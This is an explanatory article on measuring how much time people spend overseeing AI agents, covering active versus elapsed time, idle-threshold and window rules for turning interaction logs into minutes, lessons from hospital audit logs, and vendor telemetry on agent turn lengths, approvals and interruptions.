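# Measuring the Time People Spend Overseeing AI Systems

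## What counts as time spent overseeing an AI system?

Oversight time is the time a person spends instructing and watching an AI system, and checking, approving and correcting its work. Anyone who does this is a supervisor, whatever their job title. Examples include a programmer using a coding assistant, a paralegal reading a contract drafted by AI, and a clerk approving refunds proposed by a chatbot.

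Oversight time was fairly simple to measure when someone typed a request into a chatbot, waited a few seconds and read the answer. It is harder to measure with agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal through a series of their own actions, such as searching the web, editing files or running code. An agent may work for seconds or for most of an hour before it needs human input, and in the meantime its supervisor can watch it, answer email or leave the room. Whether any of that time counts as oversight depends on the definition, and the choice of definition can easily double the measured total.

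It helps to distinguish active time from elapsed time. Active time is the part of oversight time that the supervisor spends reading, typing or deciding about the AI system's work. Elapsed time is the clock time from the first instruction to the final acceptance, whatever the supervisor did in between.

### The parts of the work

Much of the work of overseeing an agent comes before it starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers described writing standing instructions, listing actions the agent must never take, drafting plans with the agent, and splitting large tasks into small ones that they could check separately. Time spent on standing instructions is hard to count because it may not belong to any single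 task. One developer described constantly maintaining one file of them for a whole codebase, and a timer that starts with a task's first instruction would miss that work.

Time spent waiting for output is harder to classify. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value of AI output per unit of energy, includes it in an expert's time with AI, along with setup, prompting, monitoring, review and correction. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) likewise divides an assisted task into specifying, waiting, checking and repairing. Both definitions fit a worker who sits in front of the screen until the draft arrives. Waiting hardly mattered with older tools. In *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), 21 programmers labeled recordings of their own sessions with an early version of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types. Waiting made up 4.2%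 of session time. But when an agent runs for 15 minutes while its supervisor does other useful work, counting the whole wait overstates the time she spent on the agent. A workable rule is to count the wait as oversight time if she is following the agent's progress, but not if she is doing something else, such as answering email. Sitting idle adds to elapsed time but not to active time, although her employer still pays for it.

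Background monitoring means keeping an AI system in mind, or glancing at it, while mainly doing something else. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely followed an agent live, and when they did, they mostly skimmed its log. Some relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as a run that was taking abnormally long. Noticing this requires some sense of how long the agent has been running, which takes a little attention but no visible action. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people have to supervise an agent while it runs, because reviewing its finished output does not reliably catch its errors, some of which are serious or irreversible. If that is right, a count that excludes background monitoring leaves out part of the work of overseeing.

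The next part of oversight is reading the AI's output. In the Copilot sessions, verifying suggestions took 22.4% of the time, more than any other activity, including writing new code. After reading, the person decides how to respond, which can take several forms. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of how people use the company's coding agent Claude Code, treats approving an agent's actions and interrupting it as different ways of supervising, and also counts how often the agent stops to ask a question. Its unit is the turn, a stretch of agent work that lasts until the agent finishes, asks something or is interrupted. Step-by-step approvals can be many and short. An interruption generally means that somebody was already paying attention.

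People also sometimes check an AI system's output after approving it. Mozannar and colleagues found that programmers sometimes accepted a suggestion and planned to verify it later. They later edited 53% of these suggestions, compared with 18% of those they had verified before accepting. Elapsed time therefore has to run until the final acceptance, not the first click on "accept".

A correction may take one line of typing, but the work that follows takes longer. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they had to review the code again after every fix because the agent might have changed other things.

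The last kind of oversight time is spent resuming oversight after an interruption. A supervisor who comes back from a meeting has to recall what she asked for, what she has already checked and what still concerned her before she can judge anything. This is active time, since she is reading and deciding. To an observer, it looks the same as reading the result for the first time, so it is usually counted as review time.

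### An invented hour

The following hour is invented, and the agent in it runs for the whole of each stretch between messages.

| Minutes | What the supervisor does | Agent | Active minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Types an instruction | Stopped | 4 |
| 4–16 | Answers email; glances at the agent four times, 15 seconds each | Running | 0 (1 with the glances) |
| 16–26 | Reads the result without touching the keyboard | Stopped | 10 |
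| 26–27 | Types a correction | Stopped | 1 |
| 27–45 | Takes a call | Running | 0 |
| 45–53 | Reads the second result and approves it at 53 | Stopped | 8 |
| 53–60 | Turns to other work | Stopped | 0 |

Active time is 4 + 10 + 1 + 8 = 23 minutes, or 24 with the glances. Elapsed time is 53 minutes, including 30 for the agent's two turns of 12 and 18 minutes. Typing took only five of the active minutes, and the one-minute correction led to eight minutes of reading. The person spent an unknown part of those eight minutes remembering, after the call, what the task had been.

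The glances are the easier part of background monitoring to measure because they can be timed. If the supervisor also wondered now and then, while writing her emails, whether the agent had got stuck, nobody could say how many of the other 11 minutes to count as oversight.

An employer might also want to measure time on duty, which is how long the supervisor is responsible for the agent and has to be ready to step in, whether or not anything happens. In this example it is at least 53 minutes, and 60 if her employer has assigned her to the agent for the full hour. The gap between time on duty and active time can be far wider. Someone whose shift consists of waiting for an agent to ask for help might be on duty for eight hours and active for twenty minutes. Time on duty determines how many people the employer has to schedule. Active time determines how much of their day is left for other work,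 and elapsed time determines when the customer gets the result.

Confusing active time with elapsed time can reverse a conclusion. Suppose that the supervisor could have done the same task by hand in 40 minutes. The agent saved her 17 minutes of active time, but the task took 13 minutes longer from start to finish. Both figures are correct, and a report that gives only one without saying which measure it used is close to useless. This problem also arises in real studies. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, was paying software developers to record how long their tasks took with and without AI. Some of them said that the time was hard to report when they used agents, because they would often work on an unrelated task until the agent was done (METR, 2026).

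### Why minutes are not attention

Even a perfect count of active time would not show whether the supervisor took in what she read. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent and six small Python tasks each. The agent delivered correct code on two tasks, code that visibly failed the automatic checks on two, and code that passed the checks but had a hidden defect on the other two. The instructions had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants dealt with the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases. In the other 43 they were mostly unaware of it, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

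The researchers distinguish perceived oversight (how carefully and successfully people think they checked), behavioural oversight (visible acts of checking, such as running a test or reopening the requirements) and effective oversight (whether they resolved the defect). A count of minutes measures behavioural oversight at best.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went to repairing the defect, which only those who found it could do. The share of time they spent not typing is more telling, at 62% where they caught the defect and 43% where they missed it. Keystroke rate and cursor movement did not separate the two outcomes, and neither eye tracking nor a smartwatch's pulse and breathing measures gave a reliable marker. The pauses in typing are compatible with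 reading and reasoning, but do not prove that participants were doing either. In a record of keystrokes, the more successful checking looked rather like time away from the computer, which makes active time hard to measure from keystrokes alone.

How much a person accomplishes in ten minutes of reading also depends on their skill. Beginners resolved 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers resolved 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

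Lijo illustrates the same problem with a thought experiment. Two analysts receive the same AI draft of a one-page brief. The brief would take 90 minutes to write by hand, and the draft contains two wrong figures. One analyst checks the draft against the sources, corrects both figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six minutes, and so looks more productive when judged by time alone.

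He also offers a mathematical model of why this happens. A worker who balances the cost of checking against the cost of a missed error will check for

κ × ln(q / q†) minutes,

where q is the error rate that the worker believes the AI system to have, κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there, and q† is the error rate below which checking no longer pays. With κ at five minutes, a tenfold drop in q removes about 11.5 minutes of checking, so long as q stays above q†. What counts is the belief. If the system really has become ten times more reliable, no more errors get through than before. If the worker only thinks so, ten times as many do, and the timesheet shows the same 11.5 minutes less checking. The model is a simple one (it allows at most one error that matters in each draft, and assumes a steady chance of finding it), and the exact logarithm depends on that. The general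 warning holds up better: a fall in review time can come from a better system or from a more credulous supervisor, and the minutes alone do not show which.

### Three families of method

An interaction log, also called telemetry, is a time-stamped record of what a user and a system did. Logs are easy to collect and can cover thousands of sessions. In a separate analysis, METR (2026) used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its own technical staff to estimate time savings. But Mozannar and colleagues point out that Copilot's log contains only instants, such as when a user accepts a suggestion, and that the checking happens between them. A log of the invented hour might contain little more than two messages, an approval and some long gaps.

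In a time-motion study, observers note what a worker does and for how long, either live or from recordings. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) labelled 143 hours of screen recordings at a resolution of about ten seconds, with separate labels for prompting, waiting, reviewing AI output and idling. This method measures the parts of oversight time directly, but it takes a great deal of labour, and a recording of a motionless screen does not show what the person is thinking about.

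Self-reports are the oldest and cheapest method. The basic form is the duration report, in which a person states how long something took. Becker and colleagues relied on duration reports for the total time per task, even though they had recordings for many of the tasks. A self-report can include thinking that no device recorded, but it depends on memory and honesty, and people misjudge how much time AI saves them.

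### Who needs the figures

Employers need to measure oversight time to work out what supervised AI costs. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks from 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) estimated that an expert working without AI needs 404 minutes for the average task. GPT-5 was about 90 times faster, but an expert then needed 109 minutes on average to assess a deliverable, and preferred GPT-5's version to the human one only 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the whole task in the other 61% of cases, the average task takes roughly 360 minutes (4.5 for the model, 109 for the review and 246 for the redoing), and the speed-up falls from 90 to 1.12. If the expert can instead keep asking GPT-5 for new attempts, the speed-up is 1.39. Lijo calculates from the same numbers that review time would limit the speed-up to 3.6 even if nothing had to be redone.

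The 109 minutes only approximate review time at work, because they come from benchmark graders rather than managers deciding whether to send the work to a client. The calculation also omits the time spent reviewing a human expert's work. Still, any plausible review time affects the result far more than the model's speed does.

Researchers need to measure oversight time to estimate how much AI speeds up work. METR studies software developers in particular because their productivity affects how fast AI research accelerates. It considers the times in its latest trial unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once, but it worries more that some developers and tasks dropped out of the trial because developers did not want to work without AI.

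Regulators, by contrast, want to know whether a review took place at all. According to Dhanorkar and colleagues' summary, the EU AI Act requires that humans keep meaningful control over high-risk AI. Time records can help a regulator mainly by showing that a review did not happen. A caseworker who approves a forty-page file eleven seconds after first opening it has not read it. But if she keeps it open for half an hour, she may have read every page or made a phone call. She may also have read it and missed what was wrong, like the participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues who spent nearly six minutes on a task, overlooked the defect and were confident that the code was fine.

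## How are interaction logs turned into minutes of human time?

Most interaction logs record when events happen but not how long they last. Researchers therefore have to calculate the minutes, and their choices of method can change the result severalfold.

Hospitals have the longest experience with such calculations. Clinicians read and write patients' files in software called an electronic health record, and certified systems must keep an audit log of who viewed, edited or printed any part of a file. As Huilgol, Adler‐Milstein and colleagues explain in *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* (2022), hospitals originally kept these logs to investigate security breaches. Researchers now use them to estimate how long clinicians spend at the computer. Clinicians spend much of that time reading, so measuring it involves difficulties similar to those of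 measuring oversight time.

### From events to a timeline

An analyst first has to collect the events and remove those that no person caused. *Patient Engagement as Measured by Inpatient Portal Use* analysed the log of a website for hospital patients. The page refreshed itself every five minutes, and the researchers had to delete these refreshes because a patient who fell asleep with the page open could otherwise have looked active until morning. Agent logs need more cleaning, because an agent that is running tests or editing files produces a stream of entries even when the person is away.

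Next, researchers group the events into sessions, which are continuous stretches of use. The portal researchers ended a session after 15 minutes without activity. The hospital's system was supposed to log people out after ten, but the data showed that it did not always do so. If researchers then add up the session lengths, the cutoff determines which pauses count as use. With a 15-minute cutoff, the total includes a 14-minute pause but not a 16-minute one.

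The analyst must then assign the time to activities. In *Characterizing electronic health record usage patterns of inpatient medicine residents*, Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2019) assigned each interval to the action that began it. If a resident (a doctor in specialist training) opened a patient's chart at 9:00 and a test result at 9:03, the three minutes counted as chart review. Applied to an agent's log, this convention would treat the minutes after an answer arrives as time spent reading it, which is sensible as long as the supervisor is there.

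Some actions serve more than one purpose. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022), a review of 102 studies based on health-record logs, gives the example of a clinician who looks at laboratory results while answering a patient's message. The software companies' own measures count only time on the inbox screens as inbox work, while some researchers count everything between opening a message and replying to it. Similarly, a supervisor who opens a source file may be checking the agent's edit or doing her own work. Of the 37 studies in the review that reported time for specific activities, only 16 described how they matched actions to activities.

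Finally, the analyst has to remove overlaps. If a supervisor has two sessions open at once, adding up their lengths counts the overlapping minutes twice. The simplest fix is to merge each person's events into one timeline before measuring anything.

### The gap rule

The usual way to decide which gaps count is to set an idle threshold and ignore every gap that exceeds it. If the events on the merged timeline happened at times t₁, t₂, …, tₙ, and gᵢ = tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ is the gap that follows event i, then for an idle threshold T

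active time = the sum of all gᵢ for which gᵢ ≤ T.

This is the same as cutting the timeline wherever a gap exceeds T and adding up the lengths of the pieces. An event with gaps longer than T on both sides adds no time to the total.

The invented hour shows how much the estimate depends on T. Suppose the log contains every keystroke (from minute 0 to 4 and from 26 to 27), the times when the agent finished (16 and 45) and the approval at 53. The gaps between keystrokes are tiny, so typing counts as five minutes at any of the thresholds below. The other gaps last 12, 10, 18 and 8 minutes.

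| Idle threshold (minutes) | Long gaps that count | Active minutes | Active minutes if a clock runs on until the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 5 | 25 |
| 10 | 10, 8 | 23 | 43 |
| 15 | 12, 10, 8 | 35 | 50 |
| 20 | 12, 10, 18, 8 | 53 | 53 |

The supervisor's true active time was 23 minutes, or 24 with the glances. The ten-minute threshold also gives 23, but only because both of her reading periods happened to be shorter than both of the agent's runs. If the first run had taken nine minutes instead of 12, the threshold would have counted it as active time too. No other threshold would have helped, since any value high enough to include ten minutes of reading also includes a nine-minute run.

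The last column uses a slightly different rule. Some software runs a clock that stops only after T minutes without input, so it counts the first T minutes of every long gap, and the total is the sum of min(gᵢ, T). With a five-minute threshold, the first rule gives 5 minutes and this one gives 25 for the same hour. The phrase "a five-minute inactivity threshold" alone could describe either rule.

Unlike health records, agent logs can show whether the agent was running during a gap. An analyst can therefore exclude those gaps and count only the ones in which the agent had stopped and was waiting for its supervisor. In the invented hour, this gives 23 minutes at every threshold of ten minutes or more. This method is probably a better starting point than treating all gaps alike, but it is far from reliable. If the supervisor's call had lasted until minute 50, leaving her only three minutes for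 the second result, the log would look the same. The method also leaves out the time a supervisor spends closely following a risky run from start to finish.

The result also depends on how much the log contains. If it held only what the supervisor sent (the instruction at minute 4, the correction at minute 27 and the approval at minute 53), the gaps would be 23 and 26 minutes, and every threshold in the table would give zero minutes.

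### Counting windows instead of gaps

METR used a different rule in February 2026, when it analysed its own staff's Claude Code transcripts. It divided time into ten-minute windows and counted every window in which the person had typed at least one message. A window counted only once, even if the person was active in several sessions. To divide a person's time among sessions, METR split each counted window's ten minutes equally among the sessions used in it. Some health-record researchers have used a similar method with one-minute or five-minute blocks.

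In the invented hour, the supervisor sends her instruction at minute 4 and her correction at minute 27, which count as two windows, or 20 minutes. Her approval at minute 53 adds nothing if she clicks a button, but it raises the total to 30 minutes if she types "looks good."

The estimate of 20 minutes is close to the true 23 only because the rule's errors nearly cancel. The two windows it counts run from minute 0 to 10 and from minute 20 to 30, and she was active for only 11 of those 20 minutes. The rule misses her other 12 active minutes, all spent reading, because they fall in windows without a typed message. Such errors may also roughly cancel over a working day in which someone sends messages every few minutes, but they are unlikely to for a supervisor who writes one long instruction and then reads for an hour, or for one who sends a single line every ten minutes while doing something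 else.

Where the windows start also matters, although less over long periods. Messages sent at 10:09 and 10:11 count as 20 minutes because they fall in different ten-minute windows, while messages sent at 10:11 and 10:13 count as ten.

In METR's table of results, the heaviest user averaged 11.3 hours with Claude Code on each day that he used it, and the lightest user averaged 1.3 hours. The higher figure is about 68 ten-minute windows, so a one-line message in each window would have been enough to produce it, whether or not he worked between messages. He may well have been working for most of that time, since METR describes him switching between projects with ten or more terminal sessions open.

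METR estimates how much time AI saves by dividing the time the work would have taken without AI by the count of human minutes, so missing half of a person's minutes would double the estimate. METR used an AI model to estimate the time without AI and compared its estimates with 34 human ones. METR does not describe a similar check of the ten-minute windows.

### Five seconds or five minutes?

Health-record researchers have used a wide range of idle thresholds and often do not say which one. Of the 102 studies that Rule and colleagues reviewed, 58 measured how long clinicians actively used the record. Only 34 of those 58 described how they defined active use or cited an article that did.

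The shortest threshold in common use comes from Epic, a large vendor of health-record software. Its monitoring platform, Signal, counts any keystroke or mouse activity as use and stops counting after five seconds without either. *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* (2024) used Signal data on 200,081 physicians at 396 organisations. Cerner, another vendor, counts the time between events less than 45 seconds apart, and also any minute with more than 15 keystrokes, three mouse clicks or 1,700 pixels of mouse movement. Even specialists can get these definitions wrong, as the review did when it left out the 45-second part of Cerner's rule, which the journal corrected in 2022.

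Researchers who built their own measures chose thresholds between 30 seconds and five minutes. Wang and colleagues used a five-minute threshold for 101 residents at Stanford Hospital and found that they spent an average of 5.38 hours a day in the record. *Association Between Conversational Multitasking and Clinician Work Behaviors* (2025) used the same threshold and describes the method as common.

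A threshold of five minutes is 60 times as long as one of five seconds, but the two apply to different kinds of events. Epic's five-second measure picks up mouse activity, so a physician who scrolls through a note keeps producing events. Wang and colleagues applied the five-minute threshold to actions such as opening a note or a test result. A first-year resident on the general medicine rotation logged about 1,670 of these actions in a typical day, for an estimated 5.6 hours of use, or roughly one action every 12 seconds. With a five-second threshold, the same actions could account for at most 2.3 hours. A threshold therefore makes sense only together with a description of what the log records. Even five minutes is short for an agent transcript, in which 15 minutes can pass between messages.

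Wang and colleagues give two reasons for their choice. The first is that 98.4% of the intervals between actions fell within the five-minute limit. But the few longer intervals can still add up to a lot of time. If the percentage holds for the first-year residents just mentioned, each of them had about 27 longer gaps a day, which together must have lasted more than two hours. Much of that time was surely spent with patients or at lunch. Some of it may have been spent reading, but the log doesn't show how much.

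The researchers also tried every whole-minute threshold from five to ten, and call the result robust because the six daily averages had a standard deviation of 28.8 minutes. That seems too generous, because six numbers with that standard deviation must span at least 50 minutes. The average can only rise with the threshold, so moving the threshold from five minutes to ten added at least 50 minutes to a daily total of under five and a half hours. An error of that size may be tolerable for a broad claim, such as that residents spend nearly half of a 12-hour day at the computer, but not for a study meant to detect whether a new tool saves clinicians 20 minutes a day.

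Inconsistent definitions also make it hard to compare studies. Rule and colleagues found 17 studies in which researchers had built their own measure of time in the record. Only three pairs of these studies shared both a definition of active use and a unit of comparison, such as minutes per day or per appointment. Of the 40 studies that used the vendors' figures, 39 matched at least one other study on both counts, but researchers in several of these studies complained that the vendors' methods were hard to interpret. Researchers studying oversight time could easily face the same choice between their own measures, which nobody else uses, and a product's built-in measure, which outsiders cannot fully inspect.

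### Checking logs against observers

A consistent measure can still be wrong, so researchers need to compare it with what people did. Only eight of the 102 articles in the review reported any validation, and most of the eight did not test the minutes of active use. Three compared residents' working hours with the residents' own reports or with location tracking, and two checked whether the log correctly showed which clinicians had treated which patients. Two others compared time in the record with clinicians' own estimates, which are themselves unreliable. The eighth compared log-in times with screen recordings. One article in the review also cites a test in which Cerner compared its figures with direct observation of 337 clinicians, but the results had not been published.

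The most detailed check comes from *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* (Yan, Husby and colleagues, 2022), a study of a tool for managing diabetes and heart risk. Observers attended 101 visits with nine primary-care physicians in three clinics and recorded when certain events happened, such as the patient checking in or the physician logging in to the record. The researchers then compared these times with the audit log.

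On average, the log differed from the observed time by 0.2 minutes for the physician's log-in and 0.3 minutes for the log-off. Individual visits varied more, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 1.9 minutes. Errors of this size mostly average out over hundreds of visits, but they matter when timing a single review. The researchers also used the observed visits to correct their algorithms, so the log may be somewhat less accurate for new visits.

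The study is good evidence that audit logs record the time of events accurately, but weaker evidence that they show how long physicians use the computer between events. A physician could spend half the time between an accurately recorded log-in and log-off listening to the patient. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may therefore overstate computer time.

They also found that some parts of the visit left no trace in the log, which they call "black holes". For example, a physician typically entered the room and talked to the patient before touching the computer. This interval averaged 2.6 minutes according to the study's table, although the text also gives 4.6. The researchers estimated it by drawing random values from the distribution that observers had recorded. This works for averages over many visits if the people in the log behave like the people who were observed. This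 condition matters because differences between physicians accounted for 62% of the variation in the interval.

Logs of agent oversight have a similar gap, between when the agent finishes and when its supervisor starts to read. An analyst could estimate it the same way, by watching a sample of supervisors and applying their typical delay to everyone else. But supervisors' habits probably vary at least as much as those of physicians entering a room. One programmer may answer a notification within seconds, while another may check on the agent once an hour.

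### What a coding agent's own counter measures

Some AI products now calculate active time themselves. Claude Code can send usage data to an employer's monitoring system through OpenTelemetry, a standard format for such data. The feature's documentation, Anthropic's *Monitoring*, lists the metric claude_code.active_time.total, which gives "total active time" in seconds.

The counter includes the agent's working time as well as the person's. According to Anthropic, it runs during user interactions, "such as typing and reading responses", and also while the program executes tools or generates answers. Each entry is labeled either "user" for keyboard interactions or "cli" (for command-line interface) for tool execution and AI responses. Only the "user" entries can serve as a measure of the supervisor's active time.

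In the invented hour, the "cli" part would come to about 30 minutes, the length of the agent's two turns. The "user" part would be between 5 and 23 minutes, depending on how much silent reading the counter includes. The total would be between 35 and 53 minutes, though the supervisor was active for 23.

The documentation doesn't make clear how the counter treats time spent reading. It lists reading among the interactions measured, but describes the "user" label as covering keyboard interactions. It also says that the counter excludes idle time, but doesn't give an idle threshold or explain how the program distinguishes a supervisor who is reading a long answer from one who has left. Before relying on the figure, an employer could test it, for example by leaving an answer on the screen for ten minutes and checking whether the counter moves.

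Claude Code also has an optional tracing feature that records how long each of the agent's actions waits for a permission decision. These times show how often the agent is idle, but they don't measure the supervisor's active time, since she may have been thinking hard about a dangerous command or eating lunch during a 20-minute wait.

### What the log leaves out

Silent reading is the largest omission when logs are used to measure oversight. In the review by Rule and colleagues, seventeen articles warned that current measures may understate time spent in the record, often because reviewing a chart involves reading without clicks or keystrokes, while six warned of overstatement. Logs are likely to understate time even more when people supervise AI, because the AI system does more of the typing and the person more of the reading. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, successful checking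 was associated with time spent not typing, and a short idle threshold would discard much of that time.

*Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice* (2026), a trial of AI support for medical paperwork, used a reasonable timing rule that can leave out time spent reading. The researchers measured how long clinicians took to edit documents, starting when a clinician clicked into the text editor and stopping at the last keystroke. They excluded the time after that because a clinician might finish typing but stay in the editor while talking to a patient or taking a phone call. But if a clinician corrects one word in the first paragraph and then reads the remaining two pages without changing anything, the rule also excludes that reading. It will tend to understate checking time most when the text is good, because careful reading of a good text produces few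 keystrokes.

Logs also miss work in other windows. METR used only Claude Code transcripts, so its count leaves out time spent in chat interfaces and other coding agents. It would also leave out the 20 minutes a programmer spends clicking through a web page to test what the agent built, except for any part that falls in a time interval with a typed message. Huilgol and colleagues mention the same problem for physicians with several windows open.

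Time spent on a display that needs only a glance is even harder to measure. Emergency departments use a trackboard, a screen for following test results and active cases across many patients. *Exploration of Electronic Health Record Patterns of Emergency Physicians* notes that the activity log cannot be used to estimate time spent on the trackboard, even though earlier research ranked it second among uses of these physicians' computer time during a shift. Much the same problem arises when a supervisor monitors a list of running agents.

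Logs don't record conversations either. Asking a colleague in person whether an agent's change to a database is safe is some of the most valuable checking a supervisor can do, but it appears in the log only as a gap. The gap rule discards this time if the threshold is low, and if the threshold is high, it also counts unrelated conversations of the same length. Twenty-two of the articles in the health-record review acknowledged that their logs missed work done away from the record.

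A count of human time can be too low because it misses silent reading, other windows and conversations, but messages written by another agent make it too high. People increasingly have one agent start or instruct others, and METR warns that the resulting messages may look exactly like typed ones in a transcript. It examined 100 randomly chosen "human-typed" messages from its most advanced user and found no obvious mistakes. Even if it judged every message correctly, finding no mistakes in a sample of 100 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%. The larger worry is that if an agent's message looks typed, a person inspecting it would also mistake it for a human's.

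Claude Code's own data can also include automatic activity that looks human. An earlier version of the documentation said that the program logs a "user prompt" event when a user submits a prompt. The current version says that this includes turns that Claude Code starts on its own. An analyst who counted every such event as a typed message could badly overstate human time under METR's rule, because a handful of automatic prompts is enough to fill an hour. METR's heaviest user sometimes runs a loop that repeatedly gives an agent the same instructions until the work is done. If the loop sent a prompt every ten minutes from midnight to eight while he slept, an analyst who didn't filter out those prompts would count eight hours of human work.

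## What do logs show about how people supervise AI agents?

The companies that make AI agents hold some of the largest logs of how people use them. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy draws on millions of interactions from Claude Code and from its public API, which thousands of customers use to connect their own software to Anthropic's models. In Claude Code, Anthropic can follow a session from the first instruction to the last. It has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions, so for the API it analysed individual tool calls instead. A tool call is one action by an agent, such as running code or sending a message.

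Only the Claude Code data include durations, and these are the lengths of turns, or stretches of agent work. They don't measure how long people spend supervising, because supervisors do much of their reading after a turn has ended.

### How long agents run between human inputs

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Few people would start another task during so short a wait, so the supervisor is probably still at the screen in a typical turn. Long turns are rare, but they grew longer. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell to about 42. Anthropic suggests that it fell because new users, whose number doubled between January and mid-February, diluted the figures, and because people returned from holiday projects to more tightly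 defined work.

Anthropic takes the rise in turn length as a sign that people are giving the agent more freedom, partly because the rise was smooth and didn't jump when new models came out. It also warns that turn length is an imperfect measure of this. Faster models shorten turns, and so do subagents that work on parts of a task at the same time. More ambitious tasks lengthen them.

Percentiles of turn length also give a poor idea of how much agent time passes without a human. One 45-minute turn takes as long as 60 turns of 45 seconds, so long turns are a tiny share of all turns but a much larger share of the minutes. A supervisor is also most likely to be elsewhere during long turns.

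### Approvals and interruptions

A supervisor can control Claude Code by approving each action before it happens, which is the default, or by letting the agent run and interrupting when something looks wrong. Anthropic found that experienced users relied less on approving each action and more on interrupting. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users.

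Anthropic thinks users change strategy as they gain experience. New users check every step in advance, so they rarely need to stop the agent midway, while experienced users watch and step in. It concludes that the two trends together indicate "some form of active monitoring".

A supervisor who interrupts must be paying some attention, but several other things could raise the interruption rate without anyone watching more closely.

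Approving an agent's steps and interrupting it may substitute for each other as kinds of control. A user who approves every step can correct the agent by refusing one. After she switches to auto-approval, she has to interrupt the agent to make the same correction. She may be watching it as closely as before, or less closely.

Anthropic reports interruptions per turn, not per minute, so longer turns could also explain why experienced users interrupt a larger share of turns. Suppose a user has a 5% chance of interrupting during a 45-second turn. If her turns become twice as long and she is just as likely to interrupt in any given second, the chance per turn rises to 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. Doubling the turn length would therefore be enough to produce the whole increase. If experienced users' turns are more than twice as long as beginners', they interrupt less often per minute.

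Experienced users may also differ from new users in ways other than experience. The figures cover accounts created after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have interrupted often from the start. Anthropic adds that they may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

Anthropic had Claude analyse 500,000 interruptions and group them by reason. In 32% of cases, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, which usually requires some understanding of what the agent was doing. In 17%, Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Users can notice slowness without understanding the agent's work. Another 7% came from users who already had enough help to continue alone, and 7% from users who wanted to take the next step themselves.

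The main difficulty is that logs don't show whether users were watching during the other 91% of turns, which they didn't interrupt. A supervisor who follows a hundred turns and interrupts the nine that need correcting could leave the same log as one who checks only ten and interrupts nine of those. The interruption rate is decent evidence that experienced users haven't stopped supervising altogether, but it can't show how much of the agent's work they see.

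### A vendor's attempt to measure supervision

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* measures "supervision" as the share of a turn's time in which a human is actively involved, and calls anything up to 30% low. The data are telemetry from companies that use Claude Code, reported by Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams. Supervision was low in 9% of turns below the 90th percentile in length, compared with 83% of the longest 0.1% of turns.

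People may abandon their agents on long runs, but part of this result is arithmetic. A supervisor who types for two minutes is active for 40% of a five-minute turn and about 2% of a 90-minute one. Jellyfish also describes low-supervision sessions as ones in which the human "barely types", so someone who silently reads the agent's output for an hour would presumably count as hardly supervising. It is also unclear how a human could be active for more than half of a turn, because Jellyfish ends each turn just before the next minute in which the human does something.

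Jellyfish's turn lengths also differ from Anthropic's. The 99.9th percentile settled near 90 minutes in late April 2026, about twice Anthropic's figure from the winter. Some of the difference may be real, but Jellyfish counts in whole minutes and includes gaps in which the agent was idle. In a small sample of very long runs, Jellyfish found agents that were waiting for automated tests or resuming every ten minutes to check something, and nobody needs to watch an agent during those waits.

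### When an AI model decides whether a human was involved

In the API data, Anthropic had to infer human involvement from the content around each tool call, and it used Claude to do this. Claude judged that humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, and in 67% on the most complex ones, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run). Anthropic thinks the share is lower for complex tasks partly because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

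When Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand, those that identified no human involvement were almost always right, but Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. For example, a transcript may include a customer's message because the agent is screening it for abuse, even though the customer isn't directing the agent. Anthropic therefore treats the percentages as upper bounds.

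These figures are upper bounds only on the human involvement that was visible to Claude, however. Anthropic also says that a customer may have people review the agent's work later, outside the API. For example, the figures would miss a bank employee who checks every letter an agent drafts. The first error makes the figures too high and the second makes them too low, and the size of each is unknown. The gap of 20 percentage points between simple and complex tasks is more reliable than either figure alone, provided that Claude was about equally likely to err on both kinds of task.

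Even if every tool call were classified correctly, the data would show how many calls involved a human, not how much time the human spent. A one-click approval and half an hour of careful checking each count as one call. Anthropic also sampled tool calls at random, so an agent that edits files 500 times has far more weight in the average than one that finishes its job in three actions.

### Counting interventions at AI companies

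AI companies have better data on their own staff. Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic employees intervened in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled.

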